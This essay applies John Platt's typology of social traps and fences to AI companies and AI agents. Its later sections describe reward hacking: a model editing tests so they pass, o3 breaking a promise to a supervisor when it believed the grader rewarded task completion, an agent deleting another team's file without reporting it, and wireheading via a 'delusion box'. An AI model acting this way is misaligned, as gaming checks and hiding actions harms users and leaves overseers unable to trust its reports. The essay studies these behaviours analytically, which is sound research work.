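# Platt's social traps applied to AI developers and AI agents

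## Platt's typology and what a case must show to fit it

John Platt's *Social Traps* (1973) defines social traps and social fences and sorts the situations they cover into classes. In a social trap, an immediate reward draws a person, an organisation or a whole society into behaviour that later harms the actor or the group. Smoking is the usual example. In a social fence, also called a countertrap, an immediate unpleasant consequence blocks behaviour that would later bring a benefit. The usual example is saving for old age, which people put off because it hurts now.

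Several behaviors of AI developers and AI agents may fit Platt's typology. An agent (an AI model that takes actions over many steps) can defeat its own goal. Companies can race to build stronger models when all of them would be safer going slower. Safety work that everyone would welcome can go undone because nobody wants to be the first to pay for it. But Platt wrote about people and institutions, and no published study appears to sort AI cases by the whole typology. Whether a case fits must therefore be argued, starting from Platt's own text, which differs in a few places from the version in circulation.

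### Hardin, Schelling and Skinner

Platt presented the idea in September 1972 in an invited address to the American Psychological Association in Honolulu, which he described as a report of research in progress. Platt, whose own interest was general systems theory, was working with the economist John Cross, the game theorist Mel Guyer and the psychiatrist Gardner Quarton at the University of Michigan's Mental Health Research Institute. They were studying how rewards and punishments shape behaviour when they read two articles that seemed unrelated to their research.

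In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), Garrett Hardin imagined herdsmen who share a pasture. A herdsman who adds one animal collects all the proceeds from its sale, a gain Hardin scored as nearly +1. The damage from the extra grazing falls on every herdsman, so the one who caused it bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals until overgrazing ruins the pasture.

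The sum is incomplete, because a total loss of 1 would only cancel a gain of 1. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980), a review of the experimental literature, adds the missing condition that the total damage must be larger than the gain. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture and each owns one bull weighing 1,000 pounds. If one of them adds an eleventh bull, every animal weighs only 900 pounds. He now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle, a gain of 800, but the whole herd has gone from 10,000 pounds to 9,900. If the total had stayed at 10,000, there would be no tragedy, because his gain would only be a transfer from the other nine herdsmen.

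The other article was Thomas Schelling's "The Ecology of Micromotives" (1971), which collects several dozen situations in which people with small private motives produce a result that almost none of them wants. In one, red and green people are scattered over a chessboard and occasionally move to a new square. Even a mild preference for neighbours of the same colour soon splits the board into sharply separate districts. Platt pairs this example with the decay of the railways. Some travellers switch to cars, the service gets worse, and more travellers switch, until everyone is stuck in traffic and would rather have the train. Platt stressed that nobody has to be wicked or stupid for these things to happen.

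What the Michigan group added was a common language for such cases, which they took from the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner described behaviour in three terms. There is a situation or stimulus (S), the organism does something (B, for behaviour), and a result follows (R). The sequence then repeats, many times over. A positive result, R+, makes B more likely the next time S comes round, and a negative result, R−, makes it less likely. Reinforcement, in this sense, is a consequence that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. (Platt's R− is plain punishment. Behaviourists use the phrase "negative reinforcement" for something else, the removal of an unpleasantness.)

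Timing matters a great deal in this scheme. Skinner held that results within a second or a few seconds shape behaviour more than results that arrive in an hour. Platt's explanation is that a quick result can be traced to one act, while a late one could be due to any of thousands that came before it.

Critics had long objected that the concept of reinforcement is circular, because a reinforcer is defined as whatever makes behaviour more likely. Platt replied that "survival of the fittest" is circular in the same way and biologists find it useful, and that food, water, praise and random jackpots work predictably as reinforcers across a wide range of organisms. Only the second reply helps much with a disputed case. If the only evidence for a reward is that the behaviour continues, every habit counts as rewarded and every bad habit as a trap, so a case needs separate evidence of the reward.

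### The notation

Platt attached two results to a single behaviour. He wrote each result as an R followed by a letter: S for short-run, L for long-run, P for personal and G for group. To count as a trap or a fence, a behaviour must have one positive result and one negative result.

| | Trap | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| Short run against long run | RS+ now, RL− later | RS− now, RL+ later |
| Person against group | RP+ for the actor, RG− for the group | RP− for the actor, RG+ for the group |

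A smoker belongs in the top left cell, getting pleasure from each cigarette and perhaps lung cancer decades later. In the top right cell, the punishment comes first. After some experience, expecting the punishment is enough to stop the behavior (B), so the later reward never arrives. The bottom row follows the same pattern, except that the opposing consequence falls on other people instead of coming later. Platt calls this pattern a reversal of reinforcers.

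A social trap needs both an immediate reward and a later harm. Behaviour that is rewarding both now and later is a good habit, and behaviour that hurts throughout tends to die out by itself.

### A group trap need not take time

Many short definitions of a social trap, including Dawes's summary of Platt, cover only the top row of that table, pleasure now and pain later. But Platt wrote that shorter and longer times are not really the point in traps that set an individual against a group. The important feature of those traps is that the personal and collective results have opposite signs. Platt's text therefore does not support Dawes's claim that "social dilemmas", the concept Dawes preferred, differ from traps partly because some dilemmas involve no time lag.

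Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues (2013), in *The psychology of social dilemmas*, divide traps and fences by whether the consequences for the group are immediate or delayed. Among the traps, people who commute by car instead of taking the bus cause congestion the same morning, while people who take as many fish as they can from a shared ground eventually cause the stock to collapse. Among the fences, a community whose members will not pay towards a fireworks show loses the show immediately, while employees who never do anything beyond their job description gradually lose the company's good atmosphere.

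A trap can set individual against collective interests and immediate against later ones at the same time. In overfishing, the catch benefits the fisher immediately while the depletion harms the whole group later, so the loss has little influence on the fisher's decision for two separate reasons. In a one-person trap, no group bears the loss, so only delay or ignorance can explain why it has little influence. A supposed self-trap that involves neither is not a trap in Platt's sense.

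### Three classes and two forms

Summaries of Platt often list three kinds of situation: self-traps, group traps and social fences. Platt's three classes are different ones.

In one-person traps, or self-traps, the actor who behaves also bears the later loss. In group traps of the missing-hero type, one actor could end the group's trouble at some personal cost, and nobody does. In group traps of the commons type, many actors each take an individual gain, and one or two abstainers cannot put things right. A few herdsmen who keep their cows at home will not save Hardin's pasture. Nor is any one of them doing wrong, since with fewer herdsmen the same grazing would do no harm. (Platt also puts two famous games in the commons class, the prisoner's dilemma and an auction for a dollar bill, though two players are enough for either.)

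Platt then states that traps and countertraps, or fences, can occur in all three classes. A fence is therefore one of two forms that any class can take, which gives six cells. The entries in the fence column name the act that people avoid.

| Class | Trap: a reward draws the actor in | Fence: a cost keeps the actor out |
|---|---|---|
| One-person | Smoking | Saving for Christmas or for old age |
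| Missing-hero | Going to work with flu to keep a day's pay, and infecting the office | Getting out of the car to move a mattress that is blocking the road |
| Commons | Driving to work on crowded roads | Paying towards the local fireworks |

The smoking, saving and mattress examples are Platt's, though the mattress comes originally from Schelling. The driving and fireworks examples are from Van Lange and colleagues. Platt illustrates only some of the cells and gives no missing-hero case in trap form, so the example of the worker with flu fills that gap. It seems to fit because the day's pay is RP+, an office full of sick people is RG−, and one person who gave up a day's pay to stay at home would have spared everyone. The worker also belongs to the office and suffers with it when the work runs late.

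Platt defines the missing-hero trap as a personal punishment, RP−, that blocks a group profit, RG+, which in Platt's own notation is a fence. The article first uses the murder of Kitty Genovese, whose neighbours reportedly watched and did not call the police, as its leading example of a social fence, and later as the defining example of the missing-hero trap. Platt was evidently using "trap" loosely there, to include fences. The mattress case is therefore a fence, although the name "missing-hero trap" suggests otherwise.

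Whether a case belongs in the trap or the fence column also depends on which act one calls B. Saving money is a fence, but spending the same money is a trap, with pleasure now and poverty later. Almost any fence becomes a trap if the omission counts as the behaviour. The sensible rule is to classify a case by where the reinforcement acts. It is a trap if the actor is repeatedly rewarded for doing something, and a fence if the main obstacle is an unpleasant first step. The classification matters because calling a case a trap suggests taking a reward away, while calling it a fence suggests making a step easier. The rule also helps prevent one situation from being entered in both columns and counted as two pieces of evidence.

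### How one person gets caught

Platt divides the one-person class further, by what hides the loss or outweighs it.

Simple delay is the most important kind of trap, and it includes smoking, overeating and failing to save. The person may know exactly what harm will follow, but that knowledge influences them less than the immediate reward.

In an ignorance trap, the person does not know that the outcome will reverse. A fish that swims into a fish trap does not know that it cannot get out. The fish is a better example than Platt's human one, a man who shoots himself or a friend because he "didn't know it was loaded". The human example is poor because the shooting happens once, no reward draws the man in, and it is hard to tell from an accident, which Platt elsewhere says is not a trap.

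A sliding reinforcer is a reward that shrinks as the behaviour is repeated, and may end as a punishment. The habit outlasts the reward, partly because the person keeps hoping that the results will be as good as they once were. Platt's serious example is drug addiction. In a lighter example, Platt says that "artificially smoked" bacon does not taste like smoked bacon, and that Platt might never have started eating bacon for breakfast if it had tasted that way fifty years earlier. Societies can get caught in the same way. Platt mentions large families and rising electricity consumption, which once made life better but later brought overcrowding and pollution. If a case fits this type, measurements over many repetitions should show the reward falling while the behaviour continues.

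Cross and Guyer developed the scheme in a 1980 book, and Costanza (1987) used their longer list in *Social traps and environmental policy*. It includes time-delay, ignorance and sliding-reinforcer traps, as in Platt, along with externality traps, collective traps and hybrids. In an externality trap, what rewards one person harms someone else. A collective trap needs many people doing the same thing, as on the commons. Hybrids combine several of these, and Platt had already singled out nested traps, which sit inside one another and keep one another going, as the worst combination. Scientific understanding of environmental problems had grown enormously while the ability to manage them had, in too many cases, got worse, and Costanza hoped people would learn how to escape traps by studying real ones and laboratory versions of them.

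### Dawes's narrower definition

Dawes's "social dilemma" is now the better-known term, and writers often treat it as a synonym. It has a stricter definition. Take a group of N people, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Let C(m) be what a cooperator receives when m people cooperate, that person included, and D(m) what a defector receives when m people cooperate. The situation is a social dilemma if two conditions hold:

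- D(m) > C(m + 1) for every m from 0 to N − 1. Whatever the others do, each person does better by defecting than by joining the cooperators.
- D(0) < C(N). Everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

Dawes illustrates this with a game for three players, each of whom holds up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but costs all three players $1 each. If all three show blue, each gets $1, and if all three show red, each gets nothing. Yet switching from blue to red always leaves a player $1 better off, because it earns $2 more and costs that player only $1. The payoffs come immediately, so this is also a group trap without delay.

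The definition fits the commons row of the grid very well and the rest less well. It excludes one-person traps and many missing-hero cases, because it requires that defecting be better whatever the others do. A neighbour who is sure that nobody else will call the police may well prefer to call. For this sort of reason, Van Lange and colleagues relaxed the condition so that the selfish choice only has to be tempting at times. Their version includes the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants to hold course only if the other will swerve.

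Dawes's definition is wider than Platt's in one respect, because it includes cases where defectors also lose, but less than they would have by cooperating. A company that loses money in a race, and would lose more by dropping out, could be in a social dilemma even though nobody is rewarded. Anyone who calls the same case a trap in Platt's sense has to count the avoided loss as a kind of reward, and say so.

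### Brechner's button-pressing experiment

Platt's article classifies some forty cases and subcases but does not test the classification. K. C. Brechner ran the first laboratory test and reported it in a 1974 dissertation at Arizona State University and a 1977 article, "An Experimental Analysis of Social Traps". Lazem, Gračanin and Harrison, in *Collaboration in Second Life* (2010), describe the test's design and reproduce some of the dissertation's results.

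Students in groups of three drew points from a shared pool, and the points counted towards credit in their psychology course. Each player had a button, and ten presses moved one point from the pool to that player's counter. A column of small lights showed how many points were left. The pool refilled automatically, and the fuller it was, the faster it refilled. If it ran out, the session ended for everyone. Each burst of pressing therefore rewarded one player immediately but hurt all three later, which combined both of Platt's oppositions.

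Brechner varied the size of the pool, 24 points or 48, and whether the players could communicate, with six groups in each combination. The figures below are the average number of points added back to the pool in a session. A high figure means the group held back enough to keep the pool from running out.

| | Pool of 24 | Pool of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Players could communicate | 212.8 | 236.3 |
| Players could not communicate | 40.5 | 180.0 |

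Communication multiplied the yield by about five when the pool was small, but raised it by less than a third when the pool was large. For groups that had to stay silent, doubling the pool produced most of the gain that communication produced with the small pool.

The groups also differed in how they pressed over time. Five of the six silent groups with the small pool pressed fast and steadily until it was empty. All six groups that could talk drew the pool down to a certain level, stopped, let it refill and started again, which produced a staircase pattern. The difference seems to arise because no silent player could count on the other two to stop. Ignorance of the rules does not explain it, since players knew that an empty pool would end the game.

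Dawes reports a similar result from a study he ran with McTavish and Shaklee, in which eight-person groups faced a dilemma once, for real money. In groups that could discuss the problem, 72% of choices were cooperative, against 30% in groups that could not communicate. In groups that spent ten minutes talking about an unrelated subject, the figure was only 32%, so the increase came from discussing the dilemma itself rather than from mere acquaintance. But Dawes called such experiments "lousy simulations" of dilemmas that involve thousands or millions of people who cannot all talk to one another.

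Lazem and colleagues repeated Brechner's design in Second Life, an online virtual world, with only twelve people in four groups. The pool replenished 113.5 points on average in the two groups that could communicate and 20.5 in the two that could not, though so few groups prove little. The two silent groups failed for different reasons. In one, the player who drained the pool said afterwards that it was unclear whether the others would stop and let it refill. The other group had managed quite well, waiting each time for the pool to fill, until one player emptied it on purpose to see what would happen. Both sessions ended early with an empty pool, so the outcome alone could not show that only the first was a good example of a trap.

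### What Platt leaves out

At the end of the article, Platt says that traffic accidents, many fights and conflicts of interest, and business failures "where there was an expectation of risk from the beginning" are not traps. Platt gives no reasons for these exclusions, but the definitions suggest some. An ordinary accident has no reward that keeps drawing the driver back towards it. In a fight over a fixed prize, one side loses what the other side wins, as in the transfer between herdsmen. And someone who opens a restaurant knowing that many restaurants fail has weighed the possible loss and taken the bet anyway.

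The business exclusion is the hard one to apply, because foresight alone cannot rule a case out. Smoking is Platt's first example of a one-person trap, even though smokers read the warning on the packet. The restaurant owner considered both outcomes before deciding and would still defend the decision afterwards, whereas the smoker expects the harm and, in a calm moment, would rather not be smoking. A single case can include both kinds of decision. Opening the restaurant may have been a fair bet, while the fifth loan to keep it open, taken because closing would hurt now, may well be a trap.

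It also matters who accepted the risk. In Platt's business example, the investor who expected the risk is the one who bears the loss. If a company knowingly takes a risk whose harm falls on other people, its acceptance doesn't settle whether the situation is a trap for them.

### Four questions for an AI case

To call something that an AI developer or an AI agent does a social trap, one needs answers to four questions.

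1. **What is the immediate consequence of the behaviour?** There has to be a reward that draws the actor in or a cost that keeps the actor out, with evidence for it beyond the fact that the behaviour goes on. For a company the evidence might be revenue or investment. For an AI model it is much less obvious what would count, particularly once training is over and the model's parameters no longer change.

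2. **Who bears the later loss?** If the actor does, the case is a candidate self-trap. If a group does, and the actor belongs to it, the case is a candidate group trap, and it then matters whether one member could end it alone (missing-hero) or not (commons). If the whole loss falls on outsiders, the behaviour may be very harmful, but the actor is not in a trap. The loss may also arrive at once, since group traps need no delay.

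3. **Did those who bear the loss foresee it and accept it?** If they did, the case falls under Platt's exclusion for business risks. If they foresaw it and went ahead against their own considered preference, delay or competition may be doing the work. If they had no idea, it may be an ignorance trap, provided that something rewarded them on the way in.

4. **What makes leaving hard?** Platt began with the fish trap, and with people who "see no easy way to back out". The article describes two kinds of harmful lock-in. In the "invisible fist", competition among many actors drives them all past a point of no return, as in an arms race. In the "invisible chain", a few parties keep rewarding one another's behaviour, as an alcoholic, a long-suffering wife, a best friend and a bartender may do. A lone smoker has neither of these and is stuck all the same, because each attempt to stop is unpleasant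 from the first hour. If nothing of the sort is present, and the actor could stop tomorrow at little cost, the behaviour is a mistake, and Platt's typology has nothing to add to that description.

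## What counts as reinforcement for a model, a deployed agent and a company

Platt's typology assumes, following Skinner, that quick consequences shape behaviour more than late ones. Skinner worked with animals, and the assumption does not automatically apply to AI. A model in training, the same model once deployed and the company that sells it respond to consequences in different ways, and the deployed model may not learn from them at all.

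### One update, step by step

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Most then put it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts. The grader is often a program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. Suppose the task is to fix a bug. The model can repair the code or edit the test so that it passes anyway, and at the start it has a 10% probability of editing the test.

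The simplest training method, called policy gradient, then works like this:

1. The model attempts the task, picking each action at random according to its current probabilities. This time it happens to edit the test.
2. The grader runs the tests, which pass, and returns a reward of 1.
3. The training program works out which change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) would make the chosen action more likely.
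4. The program makes a small change of that kind, in proportion to the reward.

As a formula:

θ_new = θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the parameters and π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s. The term ∇ log π(a | s) gives the direction that raises this probability fastest, α is the step size, and G is the reward that followed the action.

In a toy model with a single parameter θ, the probability of editing the test is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). If p starts at 10%, θ is about −2.20 and the ∇ term is 1 − p, or 0.9. With α = 0.5 and a reward of 1, θ rises by 0.45, and p goes from 10% to 14.8%. A second rewarded edit raises p to 21%. If the grader had caught the first edit and returned −1, p would have fallen to 6.6%.

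The update does what a positive result does in Platt's scheme, with s, a and G in place of S, B and R, so "reinforcement" applies literally. The old complaint about circularity does not apply here, because the grader records the reward as a number before anyone knows how the model will behave next. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) tested whether such updates teach language models to use loopholes. The researchers built four games with different flaws, such as a misleading metric or a chance for the model to grade itself, and the models often learned to exploit the flaw without being told to.

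Most training programs subtract a baseline, roughly the average reward for the same task, from G, so an attempt reinforces its actions only if it scores better than usual. An attempt that scores 0.5 where the average is 0.8 makes its actions less likely, even though the reward was positive. Once every attempt earns full marks, training no longer strengthens or weakens the behaviour, so it persists.

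The part about speed fits much less well. For Skinner's animals, the effect of a reward faded gradually as the delay grew. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), an essay from an AI safety organisation, notes that language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, meaning a set of actions that share a reward. Every action in the episode then gets the same credit, however early it came, and nothing that happens after the episode counts. If the edited test lets through a fault that brings down a customer's website a month later, the crash doesn't affect any update to the model.

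Platt blamed the fading effect of delayed reinforcement on the difficulty of tracing a late result to one act. That difficulty remains in training, since one reward at the end of a thousand actions does not indicate which of them earned it. Training works around this by repetition, because pointless actions occur in both good and bad attempts and their updates roughly cancel out over many attempts.

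### An agent whose parameters no longer change

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so the fourth step above never happens. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025) points out that an agent with fixed parameters only chooses actions, whereas people choose and learn at the same time. Strictly speaking, then, nothing that happens to a deployed agent reinforces its behaviour, but consequences can still affect its later actions in other ways.

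The most obvious influence on a deployed agent's behavior is its context, the text the model reads before each action, which includes the results of its earlier actions. If a command fails, the error message goes into the context and the agent will probably try something else. To an observer, this looks just like punishment, but the effect ends with the session, and an error from two hours ago can matter as much as one from two seconds ago if it is still in the context. A researcher can test whether a habit depends on the context by starting a new session without that text and seeing if the habit comes back.

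Many agents also keep notes for later sessions. A note such as "skipped the slow tests, nobody minded" could keep a bad habit going for weeks, and each success would give the agent another reason to keep the note. This is fairly close to reinforcement, although the model's parameters don't change. The feedback is also biased in the way that makes a trap possible, because the agent sees the time it saved and may never hear about the damage.

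Finally, the developer may use records of deployed agents to train the next version. That is reinforcement in the full sense, but it changes a successor, perhaps months later, rather than the agent that acted. An essay from Redwood Research raises the possibility that developers will also train models during deployment, which would reinforce the agent that acted, without the long delay. The essay adds that even a model that is not in training may act as though it were, in case it is.

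An expected reward could therefore have some of the effect of a real one, just as an expected punishment, after some experience, keeps people behind one of Platt's fences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a training run of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. A user asked a late version of the model for an odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model gave an even one. The model received no reward and its parameters did not change, so any experience behind the answer came from earlier training. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how often such behavior occurs.

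### A company can look ahead

Platt gave the American media as an example of organisations in a trap, even though no company gets its results within a few seconds, the way Skinner's animals did. Newspapers and broadcasters that compete for sales and ratings print and show more violence, because ratings bring in advertising. In the twenty years before Platt's article, hundreds of leading newspapers and magazines had closed.

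Two processes could produce this pattern. Within a company, managers repeat what sold last time, and money and promotions go to the people who sold it. Across the industry, companies that ignore ratings go out of business. Only the first process reinforces a particular company's behaviour. The second changes which companies remain, so it can put the industry in a trap even if no company has learned anything.

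Companies also want their reward from the start. In 1902, Hanoi paid residents for each rat tail they handed in, and people began to farm rats. In a comment on this story, Turner, an AI researcher who posts as TurnTrout, contrasts the rat farmers, who already wanted money, with a model, which doesn't start out wanting reward and is simply updated by it. An AI company is like the rat farmers in this respect. It knows what revenue is, can plan to get more of it, and can change course before it takes a loss.

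It is less clear how much foresight helps. In Platt's dollar auction, where the two highest bidders both have to pay, a player who sees the game as a whole is less likely to get drawn in by each new bid. But the Michigan group had student volunteers play thousands of games such as the prisoner's dilemma for real money, sometimes for hundreds of rounds. Pairs tended to settle into steady cooperation or steady conflict, and which one seemed to depend on the results of the first few rounds, even though the players could have worked out the best long-run pattern.

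Investment can turn distant benefits into immediate ones. When Indiana and Ohio needed new highways, they set up toll-road corporations that sold bonds and paid the builders long before any driver used the road. Platt presents this as a way out of a social fence, but investment could also lead an AI developer into a trap. Investors will pay today for profits they expect in ten years, but no similar market charges the company today for harm to outsiders in ten years, unless courts or insurers put a price on it. The immediate consequences for a company may therefore include its distant gains but leave out most of its distant harms.

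Calling a company's behaviour reinforced should require evidence that it follows results, for example that the company expands a product line after each good quarter, whatever its plan said. If the board wrote down the possible loss and accepted it in advance, the decision looks more like a deliberate gamble than a habit. Most real decisions probably involve some of both.

### How far away a loss has to be

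Some reinforcement-learning methods do make late rewards count for less. They replace the single reward with a discounted sum, which Redwood Research writes as

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.99 or higher.

Suppose an action brings a gain of 1 now and a loss of 10 after D steps. Its discounted value is 1 − 10γ^D, which is positive once γ^D falls below 0.1. This happens when D exceeds about 229 for γ = 0.99, or about 2,301 for γ = 0.999. An agent that maximises G will then take the gain, even though it knows the loss is coming. Making the loss ten times larger only doubles the threshold. At γ = 0.99, the gain outweighs a loss of 100 if that loss is more than about 458 steps away.

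A span of 229 steps is a longish paragraph if each step is a token (a word or part of one), or nearly four hours if each step is a command that takes a minute to run. When a language model gets one undiscounted reward per episode, the discount factor γ is in effect 1 until the episode ends and 0 afterwards.

This kind of discounting, called exponential, differs from the kind that psychologists often use to describe human impatience. In a common version of the latter, hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A that is D steps away has the value A/(1 + D). Compare a reward of 4 with a reward of 10 that comes three steps after it:

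| Steps until the smaller reward | Hyperbolic: value of 4 / value of 10 | Exponential, γ = 0.7: value of 4 / value of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 / 1.11 | 0.67 / 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.33 / 1.67 | 1.96 / 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.80 / 2.40 |
| 0 | 4.00 / 2.50 | 4.00 / 3.43 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 10, is undecided one step before the 4, and takes the 4 when it arrives. The exponential discounter in the table is very impatient and prefers the 4 throughout, though with γ above about 0.74 it would prefer the 10. Either way, its preference never changes, because each step that passes multiplies both values by the same factor.

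The hyperbolic discounter is like a smoker who plans to quit tomorrow but smokes when tomorrow comes. The smoker is in a trap by their own standard because they broke their own plan. An exponential discounter that accepts a gain of 1 now for a loss of 10 in 300 steps has broken no such plan. It favored the bargain beforehand and would accept it again. It might rate the bargain as bad when the loss arrives, if it no longer counts the past gain, but by that test anyone repaying a sensible loan is also in a trap.

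So an agent that discounts consistently and knows what will happen seems to be in a trap only by our standard, because we care more about step 300 than it does. This disagreement can be a serious problem for whoever uses the agent, but the agent has not gone wrong in the way a smoker has. If the agent did not foresee the loss, the conclusion changes, and it may be in an ignorance trap. The conclusion also changes if γ was never the agent's own standard. γ is a setting in the training program, and engineers choose it largely for practical reasons, since distant rewards make learning noisy. A model trained to fix bugs may have learned to care about working code, in which case editing a test defeats its own aim whatever the value of γ.

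### Do trained models pursue reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that trained agents mostly do not come to seek reward itself. The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, in which reward strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. In Turner's phrase, "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's tendency to notice rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it still has no particular reason to press it, because thoughts about the button never led to any of its rewards.

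Turner argues that models need not seek reward just because training selects for those that get a lot of it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but it produced people who want food, friends and sex, and who use contraception. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours an agent that looks for red things as much as one that seeks reward.

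The argument is weaker for language models. A language model is trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning starts, so it can produce thoughts about them, and updates can strengthen those thoughts. Turner partly anticipated this by saying that the essay had not analysed models that learn from text first. He has since accepted the point, but still predicts that ordinary training alone will not produce a model that puts reward ahead of the task.

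Thinking about the grader may also be useful in more places than any particular skill. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores this with a toy mathematical model in which each attempt at a task uses either reasoning about reward or a local skill. Whichever is used improves with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to other tasks. In simulations, more varied training made reasoning about reward more likely to take over, even when it was rare at first. But the result assumes that such reasoning gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the local skills. Without those assumptions it might not take over, and in the extreme case a model could instead memorise a good action for every situation.

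The best direct evidence comes from Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, who tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, because a model told the grader's preferences in a prompt might suspect a test. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents gave the grader and the leadership opposite preferences because a model that learned only the grader's might assume that users shared it. If both copies use the quotation marks that their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

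The researchers did this at four points in o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, using three features of coding style. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, o3's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Its relative preference among other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents stated.

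They then made honesty conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: the grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
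| Documents: the grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. The rate fell to 9% once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it expected to score well.

This is strong evidence against the view that trained models have only habits and never take the grader into account. It doesn't quite refute Turner, whose "reward optimizer" reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the promise experiment, a model that believed the grader rewarded finishing could please the grader by completing the task. The late version usually gave up the task when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, but it was also keeping a promise, so approval may not have been its only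 reason. The even-number example is closer to the choice Turner had in mind, but it is a single transcript. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect some other aim, and they studied one training run, mostly on short programming tasks.

This dispute matters less for Platt's typology while a model is being trained than after its parameters stop changing. A smoker can be reinforced without wanting reinforcement, and the update rule changes a model's behaviour whatever goals the model has. After training, if a deployed agent fits its behaviour to what it expects a grader to reward, that expectation can lead it into a trap, much as an expected pleasure can lead a person into one. If the agent has only habits, the reward that explains its behaviour was given during training, and no reward is drawing it into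 a trap now unless one reaches it through its context or its notes.

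## Self-traps in AI agents

In a self-trap, the actor bears the later loss, but when an AI agent cheats on a task, the loss usually falls on somebody else. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure of a task without achieving its purpose.

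An agent has no health or savings, so it isn't obvious what it could lose. Cheating could defeat the goal the agent was working towards, lower its score later on, or lead people to stop using it.

A reward hack should count as a self-trap only if there is some independent sign that the agent was aiming at what the user wanted. For example, the agent might have ignored the same shortcut in other runs, or made a plan and then broken it. Reward hacking fails the user's purpose by definition, so if that purpose automatically counted as the agent's own goal, every reward hack would harm the agent, and "self-trap" would mean the same thing as cheating.

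Users do lose from the behaviour of agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is a public collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents, which a language model sorted by type and harm. About 79% involved no real damage or a loss the user could recover from, 17.1% caused real harm, and 3.4% were irreversible or critical. Only 6% of the reports were about reward hacking, and many more were about agents that did too much. Nobody has verified the reports, and because they are users' complaints, they naturally show losses to users. They don't show whether the agents lost anything too.

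### The delusion box

The clearest case of an agent that loses nothing by cheating is theoretical. In 2011 the AI researchers Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Hibbard sets out their argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012). The agent's reward, a number between 0 and 1, is part of what it observes, so the agent can use the box to set its reward to 1 at every step, whatever happens in its environment.

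The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let p be its estimate of the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward it expects from ordinary work in that case, which is less than 1. The two options then compare like this:

- If the agent tries to use the box, its value is at least p, because it gets 1 if the box exists and, at worst, 0 if it does not.
- If the agent sticks to ordinary work, its value is at most rp + (1 − p). This generously assumes that ordinary work would earn a perfect 1 if there were no box.

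The box is certain to be better once p > rp + 1 − p, or p > 1/(2 − r). If ordinary work earns 0.8, the threshold is about 83%. At p = 99%, the box is worth at least 0.99 and ordinary work at most 0.802. The agent can keep experimenting until it is almost sure that the box is there, so it will eventually choose the box. Ring and Orseau make similar arguments for agents that pursue a goal defined by observations and for agents that try to predict their next observation, but not for agents that seek knowledge. Hibbard notes that their arguments are not complete proofs.

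Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a related result. Suppose one action always produces a reward of 1, while honest work earns at most 0.8 per step. The agent can take the first action at the next step whatever it does now, so honest work now can't raise the most it can earn later. Honest work also earns at least 0.2 less now, so the first action is better however much or little the agent discounts later rewards.

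"Wireheading", the usual name for this behaviour, comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Researchers put an electrode into the pleasure centre of a rat's brain and let the rat switch it on with a button. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) describe how the rats quickly became addicted to pressing the button and even forgot to eat and sleep. The rat is in a one-person trap by Platt's definition, because each press brings immediate pleasure but the rat will later starve.

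The rat is harmed because it needs food as well as pleasure, whereas a pure reward maximiser needs only reward. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward an agent observes from the reward its designers intended. With the box switched on, the observed reward is perfect, while the intended reward may be zero. The designers have lost a useful machine, but the agent maximises only observed reward and has made the best choice available by that measure. It suffers no later loss, so it is not in a self-trap.

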